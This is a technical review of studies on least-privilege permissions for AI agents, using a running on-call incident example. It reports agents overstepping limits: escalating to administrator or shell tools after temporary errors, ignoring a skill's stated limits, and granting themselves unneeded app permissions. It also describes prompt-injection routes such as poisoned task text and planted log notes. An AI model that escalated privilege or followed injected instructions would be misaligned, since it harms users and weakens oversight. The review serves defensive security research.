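*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of permissions as an optimisation problem. The system it describes, also called MiniScope, sits between an agent and the user's online services, and the agent starts with no permissions. MiniScope takes the agent's plan, which is a list of calls, and a table from each service's public documentation showing which OAuth scopes allow which methods. It places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows every method that the second allows.

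Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best result, because one slightly broader scope may replace several narrow ones. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route through the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore chooses all the scopes together with an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation over yes-or-no choices. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the grant includes scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, let $c_v$ be the scope's cost, and let $V_i$ be the scopes that allow call $i$:

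$$\text{minimise } \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \geq 1 \text{ for every planned call } i$$

The condition ensures that for each call, at least one chosen scope allows it. Zhu and colleagues base a scope's cost on the number of methods it allows.

Suppose the on-call company offers its three composites and `watch-release` on checkout, at one point per right. `observe` and `watch-release` cost 2 each, `diagnose` costs 4 and `respond` costs 6. Using initials for the composites, the three calls in the investigation give three conditions:

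$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Read logs:} \quad & x_o + x_d + x_r \geq 1 \\
\text{Stream metrics:} \quad & x_o + x_w + x_d + x_r \geq 1 \\
\text{Read deployment history:} \quad & x_w + x_d + x_r \geq 1
\end{aligned}
$$

The lowest possible sum is 4, and two grants achieve it: `diagnose` alone, or `observe` with `watch-release`. The solver could return either, although the pair allows three rights and `diagnose` allows four. They tie because the sum counts `metrics.stream` twice, once for each member of the pair.

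With more overlap, the larger grant can have the lower sum. If the company added a right to read health checks to both `observe` and `watch-release`, the pair would add up to 6 but allow only four rights. `diagnose`, which includes `observe`, would count as 5 and allow five rights, so the solver would choose it. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the cost function, and counting each right in the combined grant only once would fix the problem. Some ties would remain, since some tasks have several minimal grants.

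Ranking scopes by how many methods they allow also ignores which data they expose. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. MiniScope ranks the public-only scope as broader because it allows more methods. For a task that either scope could cover, MiniScope would choose the other one, which, judging by its name, also exposes private events.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications with 32 to 247 methods each, using requests written by a language model. They also gave several models the plan and the scope table and asked for the least privilege. They scored the models against MiniScope's own answers, so no model could do better than MiniScope. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched those answers about 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models matched them 20% to 34% of the time. On average, the models'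 grants allowed 3% to 119% more methods than MiniScope's, depending on the model and the type of task.

The models did worst where scopes nest deeply. For Google Calendar, Google Drive and Gmail, the mismatch rate could exceed 40% even when the task needed only one call. In flat catalogues such as Dropbox's, where each method belongs to one scope, there were few or no mismatches. A company that nests its composites to help administrators may therefore make it harder for a model to choose among them.

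The solver adds little time. For tasks that used several applications, runs took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, 4.9 seconds with no permission checks, and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Using GPT-5 also added about $0.063 per request. These times exclude the time the user takes to approve new scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to an approval prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

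MiniScope's evaluation measures permissions, delay and prompts rather than task success. MiniScope never withholds a scope that the plan needs, but the plan comes from an agent that Zhu and colleagues explicitly don't trust. If the agent plans to read checkout's settings for no good reason, the solver still selects the least permissive set of scopes that allows it.

### Learning roles by taking tools away

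Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test whether a task needs a tool by removing the tool and running the task again. The runs take place in a sandbox that the software resets each time. With the other available tools held fixed, a tool's necessity is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

$$N = \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{tool available}] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{tool removed}]$$

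One of their cases resembles the on-call agent's work. An operations assistant with 47 tools has to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Removing its tool for reading cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the terminal made no measurable difference. The assistant had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, but without it, the assistant read copies of the logs through the cloud tool. A system that granted whatever agents habitually used would have kept the terminal, this assistant's equivalent of `shell.exec`.

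Nobody can test every combination of 47 tools, since there are about 140 trillion. PRISM runs 512 experiments per benchmark and trains a model to predict the outcome of the rest. It then groups the records of past tasks into roles by minimising this quantity:

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[n(Z) + \rho\, h(Z)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the record of a task, $Z$ is its role and $Y$ is whether the task succeeds. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours broad roles that ignore the details of individual tasks, and the second favours roles that let tasks succeed. The last term penalises each of the role's $n$ tools, with an extra penalty for the $h$ high-risk tools that can leak data or cause irreversible effects. The constants $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the balance. PRISM tries different balances and stops adding roles when another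 would bring little benefit, which left an average of 6.7 roles. It then prunes each role to limit what an attacker could reach through it.

When a new task arrives, PRISM uses a small model called a router to pick a role based on the task's description. If the router's confidence is low, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

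Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks, AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu, with 160 tools in total. Their baseline gives the agent every tool:

| Measure | Every tool | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools per role | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |

The reported 78.3% reduction in authorisation is the fall in the first row. It counts tools equally, so removing a calculator helps as much as removing a terminal. The blast radius does take risk into account. PRISM draws an arrow from one tool to another if the output of the first can feed the second, then follows the arrows from each tool that an attacker might take over first. If $R(e)$ is the set of tools reachable from entry tool $e$, and $H$ is the set of all high-risk tools, the blast radius is the worst case:

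$$\text{blast radius} = \max_e \frac{|R(e) \cap H|}{|H|}$$

A figure of 15.9% therefore means that the worst starting point leads to about a sixth of the high-risk tools. Potential damage could have fallen by more or less, because the measure treats deleting a database and sending an email as equally harmful. The graph also missed routes in seven of 200 checks against real runs, all involving credentials that the agent passed on in ordinary prose.

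A more direct test used 486 prompt injection attacks from AgentDojo. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them when it had access to every tool, and in 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed to write something, where any set of tools that allowed the task also allowed the attack.

These results average over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, all well behind current ones. Performance was weaker on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools, where tasks succeeded 71.3% of the time and the blast radius was 23.6%. Luo and colleagues don't mention holding any tasks back while they built the roles, so it's hard to say how well the roles fit new work. They warn that unfamiliar kinds of task would lower the success rate and lead to more prompts. Learning and pruning the roles took about 13 minutes with 32 sandboxes running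 at once, and a company would have to repeat the process whenever its tools or tasks changed much.

PRISM's roles are effectively composites, but they contain whole tools and don't limit which resources those tools can access. A role for investigating slowdowns might include the tool that reads logs, but the on-call company would still have to restrict that tool to checkout's logs.

### Predicting permissions from the task text

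A third approach sets an agent's permissions when someone assigns the task. In Noyan (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, an agent receives a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is a fixed ceiling for the requester's department. The second is a classifier that reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The third is a short list of permissions that company policy forbids together. This third check made no difference on ordinary tasks.

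The classifier needs higher confidence to grant riskier permissions. Noyan recommends that it grant high-risk permissions only above a confidence of 0.8, medium-risk ones above 0.6 and low-risk ones above 0.4. For the checkout investigation, the on-call company could limit the agent to the rights in `respond` and have a similar classifier pick three of them.

Noyan tested this on synthetic office tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* had introduced the dataset earlier. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on 100 more. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of that weight on average, while the ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4%.

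The baseline for both percentages is an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. The measure also counts needed permissions that the system withholds, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. The setup that scored 84.4% left 23% of tasks missing at least one permission they needed.

Noyan compared two classifiers at slightly looser thresholds. One was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that took about 14 minutes to train for this job, and the other was the general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw six examples:

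| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks missing a needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that a task needs, had to be at least 90%. None of the settings met both conditions. The evaluation did not run the tasks, so it can't show how many an agent would have completed, perhaps by working around a missing permission.

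Noyan doubts that a better classifier would help much. One permission, `database_read`, accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants and 34% of their weight. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so a classifier that grants it for a harmless query also grants access to sensitive data. The remedy is to split this primitive right into narrower ones. Using a fixed rule for one permission also helped. When an approved list determined who could send external email, precision rose and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. The on-call company might also use a fixed rule for `status.post`, since the public sees whatever the agent posts.

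### Rules drafted for one task

None of these methods controls the details of a call, and neither do ordinary scopes. In the example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope can allow a transfer but can't limit it to $100 for Bob.

Progent, a system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, uses rules that can. A rule names a tool and puts conditions on its arguments. A language model can draft the rules from the task, and ordinary code then checks every call against them. For the checkout investigation, a draft might look like this:

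- Allow `read_logs` if `service` is `checkout` and `hours` is at most 3.
- Allow `stream_metrics` if `service` is `checkout`.
- Allow `read_deployments` if `service` is `checkout`.
- Refuse everything else.

The check is deterministic, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result, and an injected instruction can't overturn a refusal. But the code enforces a bad rule just as reliably. If the model leaves out the condition on `service` in the first rule, the agent can read the logs of all 20 services. Zhu and colleagues object that such a system relies on a plain-language instruction, such as telling the model to follow least privilege, with no guarantee that the model will apply it correctly.

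In Luo and colleagues' tests of PRISM, agents using Progent completed 76.3% of tasks, could successfully call 14.0 tools on average, and had a blast radius of 33.8%. High-risk actions went ahead in 20.5% of the injection attacks. However, Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent rules themselves, as templates for each class of task, and attributed the lower success rate to tasks that the templates didn't cover. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about rules that a model drafts for each task. It may also understate how well Progent restricts agents, because a count of callable tools doesn't reflect limits on their arguments.

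*Beyond OAuth* also derives permissions from the task text, down to the values in each call. It reports that its system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call, both on AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of the agent software OpenClaw. Perfect scores on both measures are rare in this field, and independent tests would make the result more convincing.

### Whether models can write a minimal set themselves

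If models could reliably write down the permissions a task needs, much of this machinery would be unnecessary. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, using AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 tasks that a coding agent carries out in a terminal. Before the agent starts, a model sees the task and its environment and has to list the files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permission lists, and test programs check whether the task still works under the model's list and whether an attack succeeds.

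Frontier models often left out permissions that some step of the task required while including, in the same list, files that the task never used or that held sensitive data. For the checkout task, a comparable list would include `config.read` but omit `deployments.read`. Making such a model more cautious would only make the omission worse.

Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each one became more consistent in its own kind of failure. Some wrote permission lists so broad that they exposed sensitive files, and others wrote lists so tight that tasks broke. The models Xu tested did much better, but they only had to choose from prepared options. In AuthBench, models have to write the list themselves, which means foreseeing every step of the work.

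Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first reasons through the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each entry and whether the file is sensitive. For models that tended to grant too little, this improved success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which trains agents to use fewer privileges, also draws on AuthBench as a study of predicting permissions in advance.

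### Reviewed composites or a new set for each task

PRISM produces about seven roles, few enough for an administrator to read in an afternoon. It offers several alternatives for each role. In the bug-report case, the administrator picked one that allows commenting on existing issues instead of creating new ones, because it suited the team's habits better. Luo and colleagues considered working out a separate set of tools for every task, but rejected the idea because the results would be hard to reuse or review.

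A reusable composite includes rights that a particular task may not need, such as `config.read` in `diagnose`. A permission set made for the task can leave out such rights, but no one reviews it before the agent starts work, and evidence from Noyan and AuthBench indicates that these sets often contain mistakes.

Mistakes are also easier to find and fix in a predefined set of rights than in a generated one. If `diagnose` contains a right it shouldn't, every investigation has the same problem, so somebody is likely to notice eventually, and one edit to the definition fixes it. A mistake in a generated set may happen only once, leaving nothing to correct except the model that made it. Asking a person to approve each generated set would restore the review but cause consent fatigue.

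A company can combine the two by using a reviewed composite as a ceiling and letting a model choose rights within it. For the checkout task, the ceiling could be `diagnose` on checkout. If the model requests `logs.read`, `metrics.stream` and `shell.exec`, the agent gets only the first two, because `diagnose` doesn't include `shell.exec`. If the agent later needs the deployment history, the software can grant `deployments.read`, which the model left out, without asking anyone, because a person has already approved that right for this kind of work.

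This arrangement is only as safe as the whole ceiling, because the agent can get any right in `diagnose` by asking for it. That includes `config.read`, so the company should either be content for the agent to hold that right or require a person's approval for it. In Noyan's test, the department ceilings removed only 0.2 percentage points more than the classifier did alone, and in the two tasks where they made a difference, they took away something the agent needed. This is not a strong case for dropping the ceilings, because every task in the test was legitimate, and a ceiling is mainly useful when the classifier has gone badly wrong.

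*MetaPermit* (2026) divides the work differently, with reusable rules and fresh judgements. For each proposed call, a model answers five questions:

- Does the request call for an action?
- Is its goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the goal require this tool?
- Do the arguments fit the goal?

A fixed list of rules turns the answers into a decision, and the same list was used for all seven groups of test tasks. People can review the rules once, and an investigator can later see which answer led to a refusal. The answers still come from a model, so a wrong answer can allow a bad call even when the rules are sound.

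### Task text that asks for too much

A method that reads the task text gives attackers a new place to put instructions. Suppose a customer complains that checkout is slow and adds that anyone investigating will need to restart the payments service and run commands on its machines. An engineer pastes the complaint into the request. A classifier that treats the whole message as the task may grant both rights. The agent then holds them legitimately, so every later check for those rights passes. In the delivery-note attack, a narrow grant limited what the misled agent could do, but here the attacker has influenced the grant itself.

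Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions when a description is poisoned, and leaves tests of this for future work. Surapani and colleagues raise the same problem with PAuth, since a manipulated prompt may specify a broader set of actions than the user intended. PRISM's 486 attacks came through data that the agent read while working, so they apparently don't test whether an attacker could mislead the router. If an attacker did mislead it, the agent would still get one of a few roles that an administrator could have reviewed. Rules that a model writes from scratch have no such limit unless the company caps the permissions they can grant.

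One precaution is to fix an agent's permissions before it reads any outside content. In CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts what a coding task will need, and the host software uses this prediction to set an upper limit on permissions for the whole task. The model can't see the repository's files or any tool output when it makes the prediction, so instructions hidden in them can't raise the limit. *MasDrift* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of agents. A separate agent writes one rule per tool from the user's original request, and the rules can become narrower, but never wider, as work passes from agent to agent.

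A fixed ceiling would stop the delivery note in checkout's logs from adding a right to restart payments, but it would also stop a legitimate change of plan. If the agent discovered that checkout was slow because search had run out of memory, it couldn't get permission to restart search without a new request from the engineer. The ceiling also does nothing about the pasted complaint, which is part of the request from the beginning.

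MiniScope lets an agent add steps to its plan during a task, but asks the user first. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks for full access to the mailbox, including deleting messages. The user sees that this is more than a reply needs and refuses. The task then stops, so the agent doesn't send the reply either. A hurried user who expected a prompt before the agent sent anything might well have approved the request.

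The on-call company can avoid part of the problem by having the engineer select the service from a menu. The engineer could choose checkout, type the instruction in one box, and put the customer's complaint in another that the permission software never reads. The complaint could still mislead the agent, but the grant would cover only checkout, because ordinary software would take the service from the menu.

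## Whether agents and approvers keep to the permissions a task needs

Even when an engineer picks the service from a menu, a grant of `diagnose` on checkout includes `config.read`, which the investigation doesn't need. Several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that the agent will leave this extra right unused, or that the person who approves the grant will notice and refuse it. The company therefore has less reason to tolerate the extra right.

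### Narrow tools and powerful ones

Suppose an administrator has also given the on-call agent `shell.exec` on checkout for emergencies, and the log-reading tool times out. The agent can call the tool again or run a command on checkout's machines that prints the log file. Both would work and the grant allows both, but the command uses a right that gives access to almost everything on those machines.

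Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios has a request, three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools can complete the request by itself, so an agent never needs a powerful one. In one scenario, a user wants a higher rate limit for a single service in a test environment. The standard tools change that service's settings, while the powerful ones include an administrator override that skips validation.

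To find realistic settings, Yang and colleagues graded about 3,600 existing tools on five levels, from reading public data to destructive or security-critical actions. They chose eight fields, including databases, infrastructure and healthcare, and had a language model write new tools for them. Each scenario has only two levels of tool, standard and powerful. A powerful tool exceeds what the task needs in one of five ways: it uses administrator authority, affects more users or systems, makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do, skips a safety check, or exposes more data. Two models had to agree that every tool was sufficient for the task, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

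Let $p(t)$ be the privilege of tool $t$, and let $U_i$ be the sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing tool $a_i$ is over-privileged if a weaker tool would still have done:

$$\exists\, t \in U_i : p(t) < p(a_i)$$

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as an unavailable server, but a second call succeeds. Powerful tools work the first time. An agent has five turns and fails the scenario if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

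Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios, a result that Parkinson and colleagues cite in their proposal for elastic least privilege. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rates were among the highest on infrastructure tasks, the kind the on-call agent does. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, failed 46.4% of them. Yang and colleagues suspect that a powerful operation looks like a legitimate response to a fault during troubleshooting.

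The models used powerful tools much more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 used one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In a later experiment, two Qwen models ran the same scenarios with and without the errors. When every tool worked, they used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With the errors, they used one in 70.4% and 87.7%. A company could probably avoid much of this by having the host program retry a failed call before showing the model any error.

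### Instructions, labels and training

General safety training doesn't seem to help much. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method for refusing harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This makes some sense, because raising a rate limit isn't harmful, and the model only has to pick the less drastic way of doing it.

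An instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating reduced over-privileged tool selection, but less so once tools had started to fail. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, compared this instruction with labels in each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. A standard tool might be labelled "write, cost 3/10" and a powerful one "administer, cost 8/10". They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models.

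They also noticed a gap in ToolPrivBench's scoring. The benchmark stops counting violations once an agent has tried all three standard tools, although each of those tools would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 therefore fails only 18.0% of scenarios by the benchmark's measure, but it uses a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of them. The fuller measure gives these results:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
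|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

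For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of the powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one standard tool, got an error and escalated to the powerful tool. With labels alone, it tried all three standard tools before escalating. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, the combination raised the share of scenarios this model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain of any model.

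Labels that gave an irrelevant fact, the tool's typical response time, did not reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the reduction from privilege labels seems to come from the privilege information itself. But a model that follows labels can also follow a wrong one, so the labels have to come from a source that an attacker can't edit.

Low rates in the table don't always mean good work. Llama's rate improved partly because it often called nonexistent tools after an error and failed to finish. Claude completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as incomplete, though an engineer on call might well prefer it to an administrator override.

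The exact rates are also uncertain. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once, with simulated tools. By the benchmark's own measure, Llama failed 12.9% of scenarios in their study, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 55.9%. The five large models ranked in much the same order in both studies.

Training models to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better than prompting them to. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning. A model earned 1 point for finishing with standard tools and lost 1 for using a powerful tool too early. On ToolPrivBench, Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the trained models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on three general tests. The tools used in training failed once and then worked, as they do in the benchmark, so the models may have learned that particular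 pattern. The reward also gave 0.3 points for escalating after all the standard tools had failed, so some of the improvement could again come from models delaying escalation.

### Skills as composites without enforcement

Many agents use skills, which are documents that explain how to do a kind of task, which tools to use and where to stop. A skill resembles a composite, except that the model has to respect the limits itself. *FORTIS* tests this in two stages, covering email, online shopping and file management. In the first stage, a model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one for a request. In the second, it reads the full text of an assigned skill and picks from all the tools available in that field, including tools beyond the skill's limits. The prompts don't state privilege levels or advise the model to prefer the narrowest option.

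Across ten models, failure rates were 35.5% to 52.7% for choosing a skill and 45.2% to 66.6% for choosing tools. In most failures, the model chose more privilege than the task needed, and the rest were empty or unusable answers. Failure rates reached 92.0% where a broader option looked quicker or simpler, and 96.0% where the skill's text stated its limits and the model went past them.

These rates come from a test designed to tempt models into choosing broad tools. Such tools in *FORTIS* usually need fewer inputs, much as searching every log would spare the on-call agent from working out which service to name. The second stage is also scored strictly, with any tool outside the reference answer counted as over-privileged, even if it is harmless or belongs to a different set that is just as narrow. The evidence is weaker still for the finding that the best model fails more than 85% of requests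 over both stages. That figure matches the result of multiplying the model's two success rates (54.8% × 26.1% = 14.3% success), although the stages use different requests. It also counts answers with too little privilege as failures.

Still, a company that wrote the definition of `diagnose` in a skill document and gave the agent all seven rights would be relying on the model to treat that definition as a limit. If the company enforced the same definition in software, the agent's attempt to restart checkout would fail.

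### What a bundle's name does to consent

If agents can't be relied on to leave surplus rights unused, a person could refuse those rights in advance, but only if that person notices them. An engineer can quickly judge whether "Diagnose checkout" suits the job, whereas few people would read the 120 pairs behind `respond` on every service. But the title describes only the purpose, so it doesn't reveal rights that the purpose doesn't need, such as `config.read`. AT Protocol avoids the worst cases by keeping account and identity permissions out of its permission sets.

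The on-call company could keep the title and add only the member permission most likely to surprise someone: "Diagnose checkout, including its settings, which may contain passwords." This is short enough to read, but someone has to decide which permissions need a warning.

### How often people say no

People rarely refuse individual permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes consent fatigue among Claude Code users. Flowhat (2026), a technology blog, traces the widely repeated figure that these users approved 93% of permission prompts to a write-up by Anthropic. A newer Anthropic page, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the rate at 97%.

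Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most prompts probably concern routine commands. According to the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode, which decides for the user whether a command may run, blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the decline among the human testers is what one would expect from fatigue.

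Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. They may have wanted different code, so the figure doesn't measure caution about permissions, but it does suggest that people will read and refuse a proposal that describes a whole job. This is a reason to use named bundles, because a composite that an engineer approves once per task is closer to a plan than to a stream of prompts.

### Options narrower than "Always Allow"

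ConLeash, Li and colleagues' system for checking each call against what the user has approved, is designed to make the few remaining prompts more useful. If the on-call agent asked to read one of checkout's log files, the engineer could allow it to read that file, its folder or a larger part of the directory tree. Choosing the folder would create a lasting rule for reading there without changing the rest of the permission.

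Users can also type a prohibition, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients. A language model turns it into a formal rule that no later approval overrides. ConLeash keeps track of sensitive data as it passes between tools, so compressing a secret file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, ConLeash blocked 341 of the 356 steps that broke a prohibition. It missed some of the others because of limits in its rule language, which can't, for example, distinguish a company's own email addresses from outside ones.

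Li and colleagues tested the ConLeash interface with 16 people, 13 of whom said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Each person did three prepared tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons that gave permission for a whole tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Each lasting permission in ConLeash had a limit, and a call beyond it brought up a new prompt, so the higher rate is less of a concern than it would normally be. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

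The study was small, and its sessions lasted about an hour. Those percentages measure which permissions people chose. The new prompt helps only if somebody reads it, but ConLeash reduced the number of prompts in the study by allowing 41.9% of calls under earlier approvals.

An automatic approver doesn't replace this kind of limit. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it stopped 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond the user's earlier approval, while ConLeash stopped 278. In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project but deleted a folder in another. Auto mode checks for commands that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a local folder is often ordinary.

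### Agents that answer the prompts themselves

An agent that operates a phone can press the "Allow" button itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on 67 Android tasks. The researchers inserted a permission pop-up at the third step of each task. Some permissions were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm clock. Others were merely convenient, irrelevant or invasive, such as microphone access to let the user stop the alarm by voice. Each model faced four pop-ups per task, for a total of 1,072 trials.

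The researchers also tried two additions to the prompt. A short reminder told the model to ask itself whether the task required the permission. A longer version took it through the decision step by step and told it to deny anything that wasn't strictly necessary. The table shows how often each model pressed "Allow":

| Model | Permission | Original prompt | Reminder | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
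| Gemini 3 Flash | Needed | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| | Unneeded | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Needed | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| | Unneeded | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Needed | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| | Unneeded | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | Needed | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |
| | Unneeded | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

No prompt was reliable for every model. The step-by-step prompt nearly eliminated unneeded permissions, but it also made every model except Qwen refuse most of the needed ones. Qwen still granted about half. The reminder worked fairly well for Gemini and Qwen. A few combinations of model and prompt did better on smaller tests. For example, with a step-by-step prompt, Doubao allowed all eight needed requests in a set of calendar tasks and none of the eight irrelevant ones.

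The models' decisions also depended on whether the requesting app seemed to fit the task, which shouldn't have settled them. During a calendar task, the models granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it appeared to come from the calendar app, but never when the same request appeared to come from a music app. Another comparison kept the pop-up the same and changed only the task. In it, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts, supposedly to share playlists. Qwen approved this request in none of ten music tasks and in 13 of 14 calendar tasks. Whether the requester looks plausible seems to matter more than the reason it gives.

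This is a reason for the on-call company not to let the agent approve its own requests for more rights. A request for `config.read` during an investigation of checkout would look as natural as the calendar app did during a calendar task.

### Where a smaller grant is still necessary

GPT-5.2 with labels and an instruction did about as well as any model in these tests, but it still used a powerful tool in 2.4% of scenarios. At that rate, an on-call agent with `shell.exec` would use it unnecessarily about 24 times in 1,000 similar incidents. If the grant left out `shell.exec`, the agent couldn't use it at all, even if the company switched to a less careful model. The agent tests also involved no attacker. Someone who can write to checkout's logs could plant text that argues against the instruction, but that text couldn't add a right to the grant.

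Instructions and consent are more useful where the company can't make the grant any smaller. An agent that announces outages needs `status.post`, which also lets it announce an outage that isn't happening. A person can check the wording before it goes out. If the company removes `config.read` and `shell.exec` from ordinary investigations and allows routine reads without a prompt, the engineer will see few requests other than those to post, and is more likely to read them.

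## How nested composites accumulate rights by accident

The company's on-call agents can gain `shell.exec` even if it was left out of their original grants, because they hold named composites, and the rights in a composite can change after an administrator has approved it. These changes are rarely malicious. An engineer who fixes a problem in one definition may not know which other definitions include it, and a supplier may add permissions to a role in an ordinary upgrade.

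### An edit to a shared part

Suppose the log-reading tool can't open compressed files, and an engineer adds `shell.exec` to `observe` so that agents can unpack them. The change is one line long, but three composites grow:

| Composite | Rights before | Rights after | Did anyone edit its definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `observe` | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| `diagnose` | 4 | 5 | No |
| `respond` | 6 | 7 | No |

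An agent with `respond` on all 20 services goes from 120 pairs of right and service to 140, which is every pair the company has. The change is worse for the smaller composites than the counts suggest, because an agent that could only read checkout's logs and metrics can now run commands on checkout's machines.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, spreads changes in the same way by design. Its managed policies are reusable lists of permissions that administrators attach to users, groups and roles. AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies* lists as a benefit that a change to a managed policy applies to everyone who has it, though this helps only when the change is right.

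In Kubernetes, a composite can grow without any change to its definition or its existing members. An aggregated role specifies a label rather than a fixed list of members, and the cluster's control software copies in the rules of every role that carries the label. If an administrator creates a role with the label for `monitoring`, everyone who holds `monitoring` receives the new role's rules, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The standard `admin`, `edit` and `view` roles work this way so that add-ons can extend them. KubeVirt, an add-on for running virtual machines, extends them by default and restores its labels if an administrator removes them.

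Kubernetes restricts who can cause this. People can't create or edit a role that contains rights they lack, unless they hold the `escalate` permission. This wouldn't prevent the mistake with `observe` if the engineer editing the role already had `shell.exec`.

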